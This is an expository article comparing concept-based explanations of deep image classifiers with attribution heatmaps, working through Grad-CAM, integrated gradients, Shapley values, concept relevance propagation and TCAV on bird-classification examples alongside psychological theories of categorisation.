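# Concept-based explanations of deep classifiers: whether they match human reasoning, and why attribution heatmaps fall short

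## What it means to explain a classifier, and to reason with concepts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by species, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers come from training on examples. Such networks are accurate but very hard to interpret. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain in understandable terms why a network gave a particular answer.

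Attribution methods explain a classifier's answer by scoring parts of the input, such as pixels or words. For images, researchers usually draw the scores over the picture as a heatmap. Concept-based methods instead score properties that have names, such as "striped" or "red crest". Supporters of concepts usually argue that they are closer to the way people think. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, wrote that human reasoning often comprises "concept-based thinking", and that weights on single pixels may miss the right level of abstraction. This argument is plausible, but it combines several claims and leaves open whether the explanation accurately describes the network.

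### One decision, explained twice

A network that names birds might, for example, be given a photograph of a male northern cardinal. Much of the research uses Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species.

The input is a grid of pixels, each of them three numbers. Every layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The list at a given layer is that layer's activation. The last layer turns the final activation $a$ into one raw score, or logit, for each species $k$:

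$$z_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights for species $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. A standard formula converts the 200 logits into probabilities, and the network answers with the species that has the highest logit, in this case "cardinal". Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) used a bird network of this kind in *Generating Visual Explanations*. It was 84% accurate, and its last activation had 8,192 numbers, so the logit for "cardinal" is a sum of 8,192 products.

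Training sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled photographs through the network and slightly adjusting each weight to make the right label more probable. The labels are species names, so nothing in training requires any of the 8,192 numbers to represent a crest.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird "cardinal". A heatmap highlights the bird's head because some method gave those pixels high scores, but the viewer still has to work out what about the head mattered. A concept explanation lists features such as "red crest, black mask, thick bill", perhaps with a number beside each, but it can only use a vocabulary that somebody chose beforehand. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) prints the bird vocabulary used in its experiments. It includes "cone beak", which is close to a thick bill. But the crown colours are blue, brown,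 grey, yellow, black and white, the head patterns are "eyebrow" and "plain", and red is missing from the primary colours, so an explanation limited to this vocabulary cannot describe a cardinal as red.

Both explanations are post-hoc if they are applied to a network after its training. A concept bottleneck model instead has the explanation built in, because it first predicts a score for each named concept and then predicts the species from those scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) states the defining constraint that the predicted class depends on the photograph only through the predicted concepts. Post-hoc methods work on networks that already exist, but built-in explanations have a stronger claim to being faithful, since the network uses the concept scores to make its prediction.

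Built-in interpretability is still only a claim, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against taking it on trust. CUB shows how it can go wrong. According to the audit, the usual version of the dataset sets concept labels by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a cardinal carries the same labels, even if the bill is out of sight. A network trained on those labels could learn to raise its "cone beak" score when it detects other signs of a cardinal. The species prediction would still pass through that score, but the score's name would be wrong.

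### Faithful and understandable

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes. It is understandable if people interpret it as intended, even if it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people.

An explanation can easily be faithful without being understandable. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) points out that listing all of a network's operations and parameters gives a complete explanation of it. For the bird network, that list is faithful by construction, but nobody could learn anything about cardinals from it.

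*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) includes an example of the opposite case, a sentence a child could follow that justifies the answer "cardinal" by pointing to "a red bird with a red beak and a black face". In the 2016 system on which this work builds, a separate text generator writes such sentences from the image features and the predicted species. It is trained to match people's descriptions of the photographs and to use wording from which a second program can guess the species. Nothing checks whether the bird network relied on the beak. The researchers acknowledged this by calling their sentences justifications, as opposed to "introspection" explanations of how the network reached its output.

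The 2018 paper also addressed the generator's tendency to mention attributes that are typical of the species but absent from the picture. It added a "phrase-critic", a model that scores how well each phrase matches a region of the image. The critic learns from correct sentences paired with altered ones, in which "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". This makes the sentences more accurate about the image, but not about how the network classified it. Cardinals typically have black faces, and one may be visible in the picture, but citing "black face" is a faithful explanation only if that feature affected the logit.

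An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the heatmaps would never show how the classifier reached its answers.

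Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but they have no agreed way to translate those numbers into reasons, so they can't check directly whether an explanation is faithful. They rely on indirect tests, each of which makes an assumption. One common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the answer changes. It assumes, roughly, that the parts contribute independently of one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation short of the full computation leaves something out, so critics who look hard enough will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems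 right, and it means that a single failed test should count against a method without ruling it out.

### Three claims inside "matches human reasoning"

Suppose the cardinal explanation is faithful. Someone who then says that it matches human reasoning could mean any of three things.

The claim that a concept-based explanation matches human reasoning might be about vocabulary, meaning that the network has internal states that track properties a birdwatcher would name, such as crests, masks and bills. It might be about combination, meaning that the network puts those properties together as a person does. Two people can look at the same crest and bill and still reach different judgments if one treats the bill as decisive and the other counts it as one feature among several. Or the claim might be about use, meaning that a person who has read the explanation can predict what the network will do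 next.

People can learn to predict a classifier's answers even if it doesn't reason as they do. For example, a network might answer "cardinal" whenever there is snow in the background, because its training photographs of cardinals came from winter bird feeders. Anyone told about the snow could predict its answers, but people don't identify cardinals that way.

The predictive kind of match is called simulatability, meaning how well a person given the explanation can predict the network's output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) separates two tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input, such as a cardinal with its crest painted out. The study first measures how well people predict without explanations, because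 they would get some answers right anyway.

*ConSim* (2025) sets out a procedure for testing concept explanations. The guesser reads a description of the task and of the concepts the network uses overall, studies examples together with the network's answers, and then predicts its answers on new examples. The guesser sees no explanation while predicting, because anybody given "red crest, black mask, thick bill" could say "cardinal" without understanding the network.

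Simulatability measures how well a person can predict the network's answer, right or wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of bird classifiers on people, counts a guess as a success if it matches the network's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. An expert who names every bird correctly can therefore score badly by failing to foresee the network's errors.

### What psychologists mean by a concept

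The claim about combination needs an account of how people combine properties, and psychologists have offered several that conflict.

The oldest treats a concept as a definition, a set of features that are each necessary and together sufficient. On this view every member of a category is as good a member as any other. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, gave evidence against that. They asked people to list the attributes of things whose typicality others had already rated. The most typical members turned out to share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. A robin is a better bird than a penguin. From such findings grew prototype theory, in which people compare a new case with a summary of the category's central tendency. (In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch denied offering a model of how adult minds carry out categorisation.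 The processing models are other people's work.)

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify things using stored individual examples, without a summary of the category. When people see a new bird, they recall birds that resemble it. The probability that they answer "cardinal" is the new bird's total similarity to remembered cardinals, divided by its total similarity to all remembered birds. The similarity between two birds is the product of one number per feature, which is 1 if the birds agree on that feature and between 0 and 1 if they differ. One sufficiently important difference can therefore make the similarity low, however many other features match. Medin and Schaffer give the example of mannequins, which look like people in many respects but which no one takes for people.

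Prototype theory, in the form that Medin and Schaffer give it, adds. Each feature votes for or against the category with some weight, and the total decides. Their worked example shows how far apart the two rules are. Here it is with their colour, form, size and position relabelled as parts of a bird (1 means present):

| Bird | Red body | Crest | Black mask | Thick bill | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
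| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | cardinal |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | cardinal |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | cardinal |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | other |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | other |
| New | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |

No weighted sum of these four features can classify all six labelled birds correctly. Birds 2 and 6 differ only in that bird 2 has a mask, and only bird 2 is a cardinal, so the mask must have a positive weight. But adding a mask to bird 3, a cardinal, gives bird 5, which is not one, so the weight must also be negative. The exemplar rule, with every mismatch set at 0.3, favours the correct label for all six. It also gives the new bird a 61% probability of being a cardinal, whereas a sum with equal weights comes to exactly zero and favours neither label.

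This matters for concept explanations because a list of concepts with one importance score each suggests that the scores add up. Adding is a fair picture of human judgement if prototype theory is right. It can also imitate a definition, for example by giving crest, mask and bill one point each and requiring more than two and a half. It fits exemplar theory badly, because in that theory the value of a mask depends on the bird's other features. The network itself need not be limited to adding concepts. Its logit is a weighted sum of activations, but earlier layers may have built those activations from combinations such as "mask together with crest". Reducing the computation to one number per named concept loses these combinations.

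A fourth account fits the weighted sum least well. Murphy and Medin (1985), in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, argued that similarity is too loose to explain what makes a category coherent, and that people rely on background knowledge of why features occur together. In their example, observers conclude that a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk, though no one would list "in a pool with clothes on" as an attribute of drunkenness. Similarly, a birdwatcher who knows about moulting will accept that a bald bird in late summer is a cardinal, an inference that no score for "crest" can capture.

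### People's own reasons as a standard

People can be wrong about their own reasons, so asking them why they said "cardinal" is not a reliable way to compare their reasoning with the network's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by at a stall judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what would plausibly cause a choice, so their reports are accurate when those theories happen to be right. The bird-sentence generator has a similar problem.

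There are reasons not to agree with them completely. By their own account, they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) got a much more favourable result in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those inferred from the choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who had seen all of a person's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests some real introspection. The corresponding correlation was lower for school choice, averaging 0.39 in one of the studies in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024).

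Recognising a bird differs from all of these tasks. The home-hunters had nine attributes in front of them and weighed them deliberately, whereas a practised birdwatcher recognises a cardinal at a glance, and Nisbett and Wilson thought people had almost no awareness of their perceptual processes. "I could tell by the crest" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how the birdwatcher recognised the bird, which one can test by covering the crest and asking again.

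## How attribution heatmaps are computed and what they leave unsaid

Covering the crest and asking again also works on a network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of a photograph and measured how the classifier's output changed. This is occlusion, the simplest attribution method. If $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, the score of a region $R$ of photograph $x$ is the drop in that logit when something neutral, such as a grey square, covers the region:

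$$A_R = z_c(x) - z_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

Moving the square across the picture and colouring each position by its score produces a heatmap. Occlusion works on any classifier, but it needs one run of the network for every position of the square. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a score may also fall simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered image.

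### Gradients, channels and coalitions

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when a pixel changes very slightly. They reasoned from a simple case. If the logit were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to a particular photograph $x_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

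$$z_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes every number in $w$. A colour photograph has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so each pixel gets three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value. Their map therefore can't show which colour mattered, or whether more of it would raise or lower the logit.

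Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which add up the gradients over a whole series of pictures. The series starts from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and moves in a straight line to the photograph. The score of pixel value $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline, so they account for the whole of that difference.

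The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any black pixel. A purely black pixel in a cardinal's mask would therefore score zero, even if the network relied heavily on the mask.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of the network. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, a layer's activation is a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel responds to some pattern, and each cell of its grid corresponds to an area of the photograph. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell and averages it over the $Z$ cells of each channel $A^k$, which gives one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

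$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t)$$

For two standard networks, VGG and AlexNet, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to fit the photograph.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features of an input as the players. Let $F$ be the set of features, $n$ their number, and $v(S)$ the output one would expect if only the features in $S$ were known. Then the score of feature $i$ is

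$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Just 20 image regions have more than a million subsets, so practical versions only sample them. A network also can't accept a photograph with missing regions, so software has to fill them, for example with average values. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the common ways of doing this assume that features are independent or that the model is linear.

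They also proved that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores total the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Other theorems show serious limits on what such scores can reveal.

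### A worked example

These methods can give opposite answers about the same function. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated this with a tiny network equivalent to

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if a bird's crest is visible and 0 if it isn't, and $x_2$ does the same for its black mask. Either feature is enough to raise $f$ from 0 to 1, and having both raises it no further, so $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(1,0) = f(0,1) = f(1,1) = 1$. The results below show what each method gives for a bird with both features, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline.

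- **Gradient.** At $(1,1)$ the quantity inside the ReLU is $-1$. A tiny change in either feature leaves it negative, so the output stays at 1 and both gradients are 0.
- **Occlusion.** Removing the crest gives $f(0,1) = 1$, so the output doesn't drop. The same goes for the mask, and both scores are 0.
- **Integrated gradients.** The straight path from the baseline passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Along it the output is $2\alpha$ until $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and 1 from then on. Each derivative is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which makes both scores $\tfrac{1}{2}$.
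- **Shapley values.** If the crest arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the mask then adds nothing. If the mask arrives first, the roles swap. Averaging the two orders gives each feature $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

Grad-CAM needs channels, but its weights are gradients taken at the photograph, so it would also give zeros if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two channels.

Shrikumar and colleagues regarded the zeros as a failure because they hide features that have already pushed the output as high as it will go. Sundararajan and colleagues went further and made it an axiom that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score. But zero is the correct score for the crest if the question is whether hiding it would stop the network from classifying the image as a cardinal, because it wouldn't. If the question is how to divide the credit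 for the rise from 0 to 1, each feature should get half. The methods disagree because the gradient and occlusion measure the effect of changing the complete image, by a tiny amount for the gradient and a large one for occlusion, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the change in output between the baseline and the complete image.

Attributing half of the output to each feature is still a rather incomplete description of the network. Consider a second function, $g(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which equals 1 only if both features are present. The same calculations at $(1,1)$ give the following.

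| Method | $f$: either feature is enough | $g$: both features are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish "crest or mask" from "crest and mask" here, though a birdwatcher would consider these very different rules. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that integrated gradients do not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses. The two methods can also give different results. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

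### Where, but not what

The features in the worked example already had names, but a real heatmap scores only pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a heatmap for a network that classified a bird as a northern flicker. The head is brightest, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but the map doesn't show whether the network used the colour of these marks, their shape, or both. They add that heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species, so a viewer can learn little from the bright patch about what makes this bird a flicker.

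Grad-CAM's weights $\alpha_k$ contain information about which channels a network uses, but summing over channels can erase it. Suppose that one channel responds to black and another to thick bills. On a coarse grid, a cardinal's black mask and bill can fall in the same cell, so suppose also that both channels equal 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. One network computes its cardinal logit by averaging the "black" channel, and a second network does so by averaging the "thick bill" channel. In each network, Grad-CAM gives the used channel a weight of $1/Z$ and the other a weight of zero, so the two heatmaps are identical. Yet the first network would also give high cardinal scores to other black-faced birds, and the second to other thick-billed ones.

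Selvaraju and colleagues found that their map located a cat well but was too coarse to show why the network had answered "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied it by a finer gradient map, which brought out the stripes, the pointed ears and the eyes. A viewer who sees the stripes highlighted can probably rule out the shape of the paws, but still can't tell whether the network responded to the stripes' colour or their spacing.

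The problem is smaller for text, because words are units that people can already name. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. For a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, the scores marked "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. A reader can easily see that this cue is spurious. The case for concepts over heatmaps is therefore strongest for images, where a single patch has a colour, a shape and a texture at once.

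### Incomplete explanations and false ones

The two identical Grad-CAM maps above are accurate but incomplete. In each network, the activity that raised the logit was in the bright cell, but the maps leave out other information. Heatmaps have also been criticized as inaccurate, for example because some methods produce much the same picture after experimenters replace a network's trained weights with random ones. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. If a map highlights the wrong region, labelling that region "crest" makes the error more specific without correcting it.

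In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin criticizes post-hoc explanations of black boxes, which are models whose workings people can't follow. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the rest, and users can't tell which those are. She also shows two heatmaps for a picture of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same, so neither can explain why the model classified the picture as a dog rather than a flute.

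She recommended using models that people can understand directly, at least for high-stakes decisions. She denied that this generally reduces accuracy, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of past arrests. For images, she pointed to networks, including one from her own group, that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures.

Lundberg and Lee described an attribution as a simple model that approximates the original by adding up scores. For the small network $f$, that surrogate is $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. It is correct when both features are present or both are absent, but for a bird with only a crest it gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$ when the true output is 1. Anyone who uses the scores to predict the network's behaviour will therefore make the kind of error that Rudin described. But the scores are correct if they are read only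 as dividing the credit for one output under a stated rule. Rudin's argument is thus strong against explanations meant to stand in for the model, and much weaker against partial descriptions of it.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations by comparing them to idealised scientific models, which help people understand a subject despite misdescribing it in some respects. This seems right in principle, but people looking at a heatmap often don't know which idealisations it involves, as scientists usually do with their own models. The comparison is therefore most helpful when the method's limits are known.

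Other replies are practical. Achtibat and colleagues object that inherently explainable models need special architectures, data, labels or training, and don't help explain the ordinary networks people already use. Selvaraju and colleagues gave the same reason for leaving the network unchanged. An earlier heatmap method required a change to the architecture, and in their comparison the altered network misclassified 33.4% of test images, against 30.4% for the original. This loss of accuracy is real but has little bearing on Rudin's claim, because the altered network was no more understandable than the original except that it produced a heatmap. The need to examine existing networks is the better reply, and it justifies studying post-hoc methods, but not deploying a black box where an understandable model would do as well.

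### Asking a narrower question

One answer to the husky and the flute is that the viewer wanted a comparison and the method wasn't asked for one. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort heatmaps by the question they address. A map can concern one class alone or contrast it with an alternative, and it can concern a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs. Most existing methods explain a single score, so the researchers obtain the other maps by giving the method a different score to explain. If $f_A$ is the network's score for class $A$ and $G$ is a group of classes, the substitutions look like this for birds:

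| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why a cardinal? | $f_A$ |
| Why a cardinal and not a summer tanager? | $f_A - f_B$ |
| Why a cardinal and not some other songbird? | $f_A - \sum_{c \in G} f_c$ |
| Why a songbird? | $\sum_{c \in G} f_c$ |
| Why a songbird and not a bird of prey? | $\sum_{c \in G_1} f_c - \sum_{c \in G_2} f_c$ |

The contrastive version of Grad-CAM also drops the final ReLU, since evidence against a class matters in a comparison. The contrastive map is then one class's map minus the other's, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Male summer tanagers, for example, are red all over but lack the cardinal's crest and mask. If red plumage raises both logits equally, it cancels out, and the remaining evidence should lie around the cardinal's head.

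To test such maps, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% of the image up to 90%, and tracked the probabilities of the relevant classes. For one standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 on contrasts between two classes and integrated gradients scored 13.5. A method that several of the same researchers had developed earlier scored highest, at 25.1. They also concluded that broad groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the evidence is weak because they compared scores calculated with different formulas.

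Contrastive maps are an improvement for a viewer who knows both birds, because knowing how the two species differ around the head narrows down what the bright patch could mean. But the map still shows only a location. The network that relied on black and the one that relied on thick bills would again produce the same bright cell if neither feature counted towards "tanager". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues left concept explanations out of their experiments and listed a connection with such explanations as future work.

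### One heatmap per concept

Another answer is to stop adding the channels together. Achtibat and colleagues did this with concept relevance propagation, which builds on an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The older method starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, under the name "relevance". Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

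$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to $j$. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms an ordinary heatmap. The concept version sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero at a chosen layer, then continues down to the pixels. This gives a separate heatmap for each channel, whose values sum to that channel's contribution to the prediction. To show what a channel responds to, the method displays the dataset pictures in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction.

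For the flicker, this separated "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from two "dots" channels on the torso and "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the ordinary heatmap had emphasised the head. A second example shows more clearly what a single map leaves out. In a network that recognises everyday objects, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all became active on the buttons of a remote control. Two of them responded to round buttons and counted in favour of "remote control". A third responded to keyboard layouts and counted against it, and the fourth had no effect. For a laptop, the effects of the first three were almost reversed.

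The method inherits the weaknesses of relevance propagation. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give the same output for every input and showed that relevance propagation scores them differently. This matters less here, because two networks with the same outputs may well use different internal concepts. It would be a serious fault in a method meant to describe only how outputs depend on inputs.

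The names are a bigger difficulty. Achtibat and colleagues chose "red spot" and "black eyes" based on what they called their subjective understanding of the example pictures. A channel can also play different roles for different classes, so any single name for it would mislead some readers. One channel that responded to thin white strokes helped the network recognise safes by a watermark on the photographs, but it also helped detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

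Two later methods name concepts automatically. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in a common space so that software can measure how well they match. CE-FAM trains a small network to turn the classifier's activations into an approximation of CLIP's representation of the picture. The match between that output and a word such as "yellow" is the concept score, and running Grad-CAM on this score instead of the class logit gives a heatmap for "yellow". To measure the concept's contribution, the method masks the channels that matter most to the concept score and records how far the class probability falls.

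Kuroki and Yamasaki checked the regions against outlines drawn by people, on a scale where a random region scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With the best of four candidate maps for each concept, 24.7% of regions scored above 0.5, compared with 19.9% for the better of two earlier methods. For colours, only 11.4% did, compared with 27.0% for the earlier method. This weakness matters because a main purpose of concept heatmaps is to distinguish colour from shape. They also acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the contributions.

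*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a language model, to propose visual attributes of each class as candidate concepts. A second model located and outlined these attributes in the photographs, and the researchers kept those that appeared often enough and covered enough of the object. For each concept, they averaged the classifier's activations over 100 outlined examples and subtracted the average over 100 examples of other attributes. They used the resulting direction to map where the concept appears in new pictures, then multiplied that map by a relevance map to get the concept's heatmap. The final explanation sums these heatmaps, weighting each by how much the class probability falls when the concept's region is blacked out. So far the method produces such maps only for convolutional networks, not for vision transformers, the main alternative design.

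On bird photographs, the combined map was slightly better than ordinary heatmaps at picking out pixels whose removal lowers the class probability. With one standard network it scored 8.2 (lower is better), against 9.2 for the best rival and 12.6 for Grad-CAM. This score measures only how well the map locates those pixels, so swapping all the concept names would not change it. The weights also cannot distinguish between concepts that occupy the same region. For the red-winged blackbird, GPT-4o's suggestions included both "black beak" and "black pointed beak". Blacking out the beak removes its colour and shape together, so if both concepts are mapped to that region, they get the same weight whichever one the network uses.

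A heatmap alone leaves the viewer to decide what a region means. All three methods address this by adding names from outside the classifier, supplied by the researchers, CLIP or GPT-4o, so each method also needs evidence that its names are right. For the blackbird, that would require a picture in which the beak changes colour but keeps its shape.

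## How concept explanations are computed

The main methods for computing concept explanations differ in when the concepts are named. With TCAV, a person chooses a concept and collects pictures of it before examining a trained network. Discovery methods first identify recurring patterns in the network's activations, which people or software then name. The developers of a concept bottleneck model usually choose the concepts before training and build the classifier around them.

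### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". Suppose a user wants to know whether red crests count towards the answer "cardinal" in a trained bird network. The user needs some pictures of red crests, some random pictures and a set of cardinal photographs. The concept pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 pictures from a search engine. The method has four steps:

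1. Run the concept pictures and the random pictures through the network and record the activation $a$ that each produces at a chosen layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. It finds a flat boundary between them. The vector $v$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the concept's side is the concept direction.
3. For each cardinal photograph $x$, calculate how fast the cardinal logit $z_k$ would change if the activation moved slightly in that direction.
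4. Report the share of cardinal photographs for which this change is positive.

In symbols, with $X_k$ for the set of cardinal photographs,

$$S(x) = \nabla_a z_k \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A layer with only two numbers is enough for an example. Suppose that the red-crest pictures produce activations in a small round cluster at $(5, 4)$ and the random pictures produce one of the same size at $(1, 1)$. The boundary then runs midway between the clusters. The step from one to the other is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Let the rest of the network compute the cardinal logit as

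$$z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 3) - a_2$$

Four of five cardinal photographs have an $a_1$ above 3. Their gradient is $(2, -1)$, which gives $S = 2 \times 0.8 - 0.6 = 1.0$. In the fifth photograph $a_1$ is 2, so the ReLU outputs zero, the gradient is $(0, -1)$ and $S = -0.6$. The TCAV score is 0.8 because $S$ is positive for four of the five photographs.

The score counts only signs, so it would still be 0.8 if the four positive values had been 0.01. It also depends heavily on the layer. At the last layer, the logit is a weighted sum, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and the score can only be 0 or 1. Because TCAV relies on gradients, it can also miss a feature that the network uses. In the small network described earlier, where either a crest or a mask is enough, the gradient is zero for a bird with both. If every cardinal had both, none would count as positive and the crest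 would score 0.

Step 2 always produces a direction, even if the "concept" pictures are a random collection. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different batches of random pictures, typically 500 times, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. A score of 0.5 means that moving in the concept direction raises the logit about as often as it lowers it. They kept only the concepts that passed this test. A concept with a score near 0 can also pass, and it counts as evidence against the class.

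Users can also replace the random pictures with pictures of a contrasting concept. Kim and colleagues did this for textures, comparing striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones. For the cardinal, comparing red crests with grey crests should cancel most of what they share, including their shape, and leave a direction that mainly reflects colour.

For two standard image networks, the scores confirmed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In a test where Kim and colleagues knew the approximate right answer, the scores tracked it closely. The researchers also checked the learned directions by using them to rank pictures. A direction learned from photographs of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, presumably because the executives wore suits and ties, so a direction can reflect more of what is in its example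 pictures than their label suggests.

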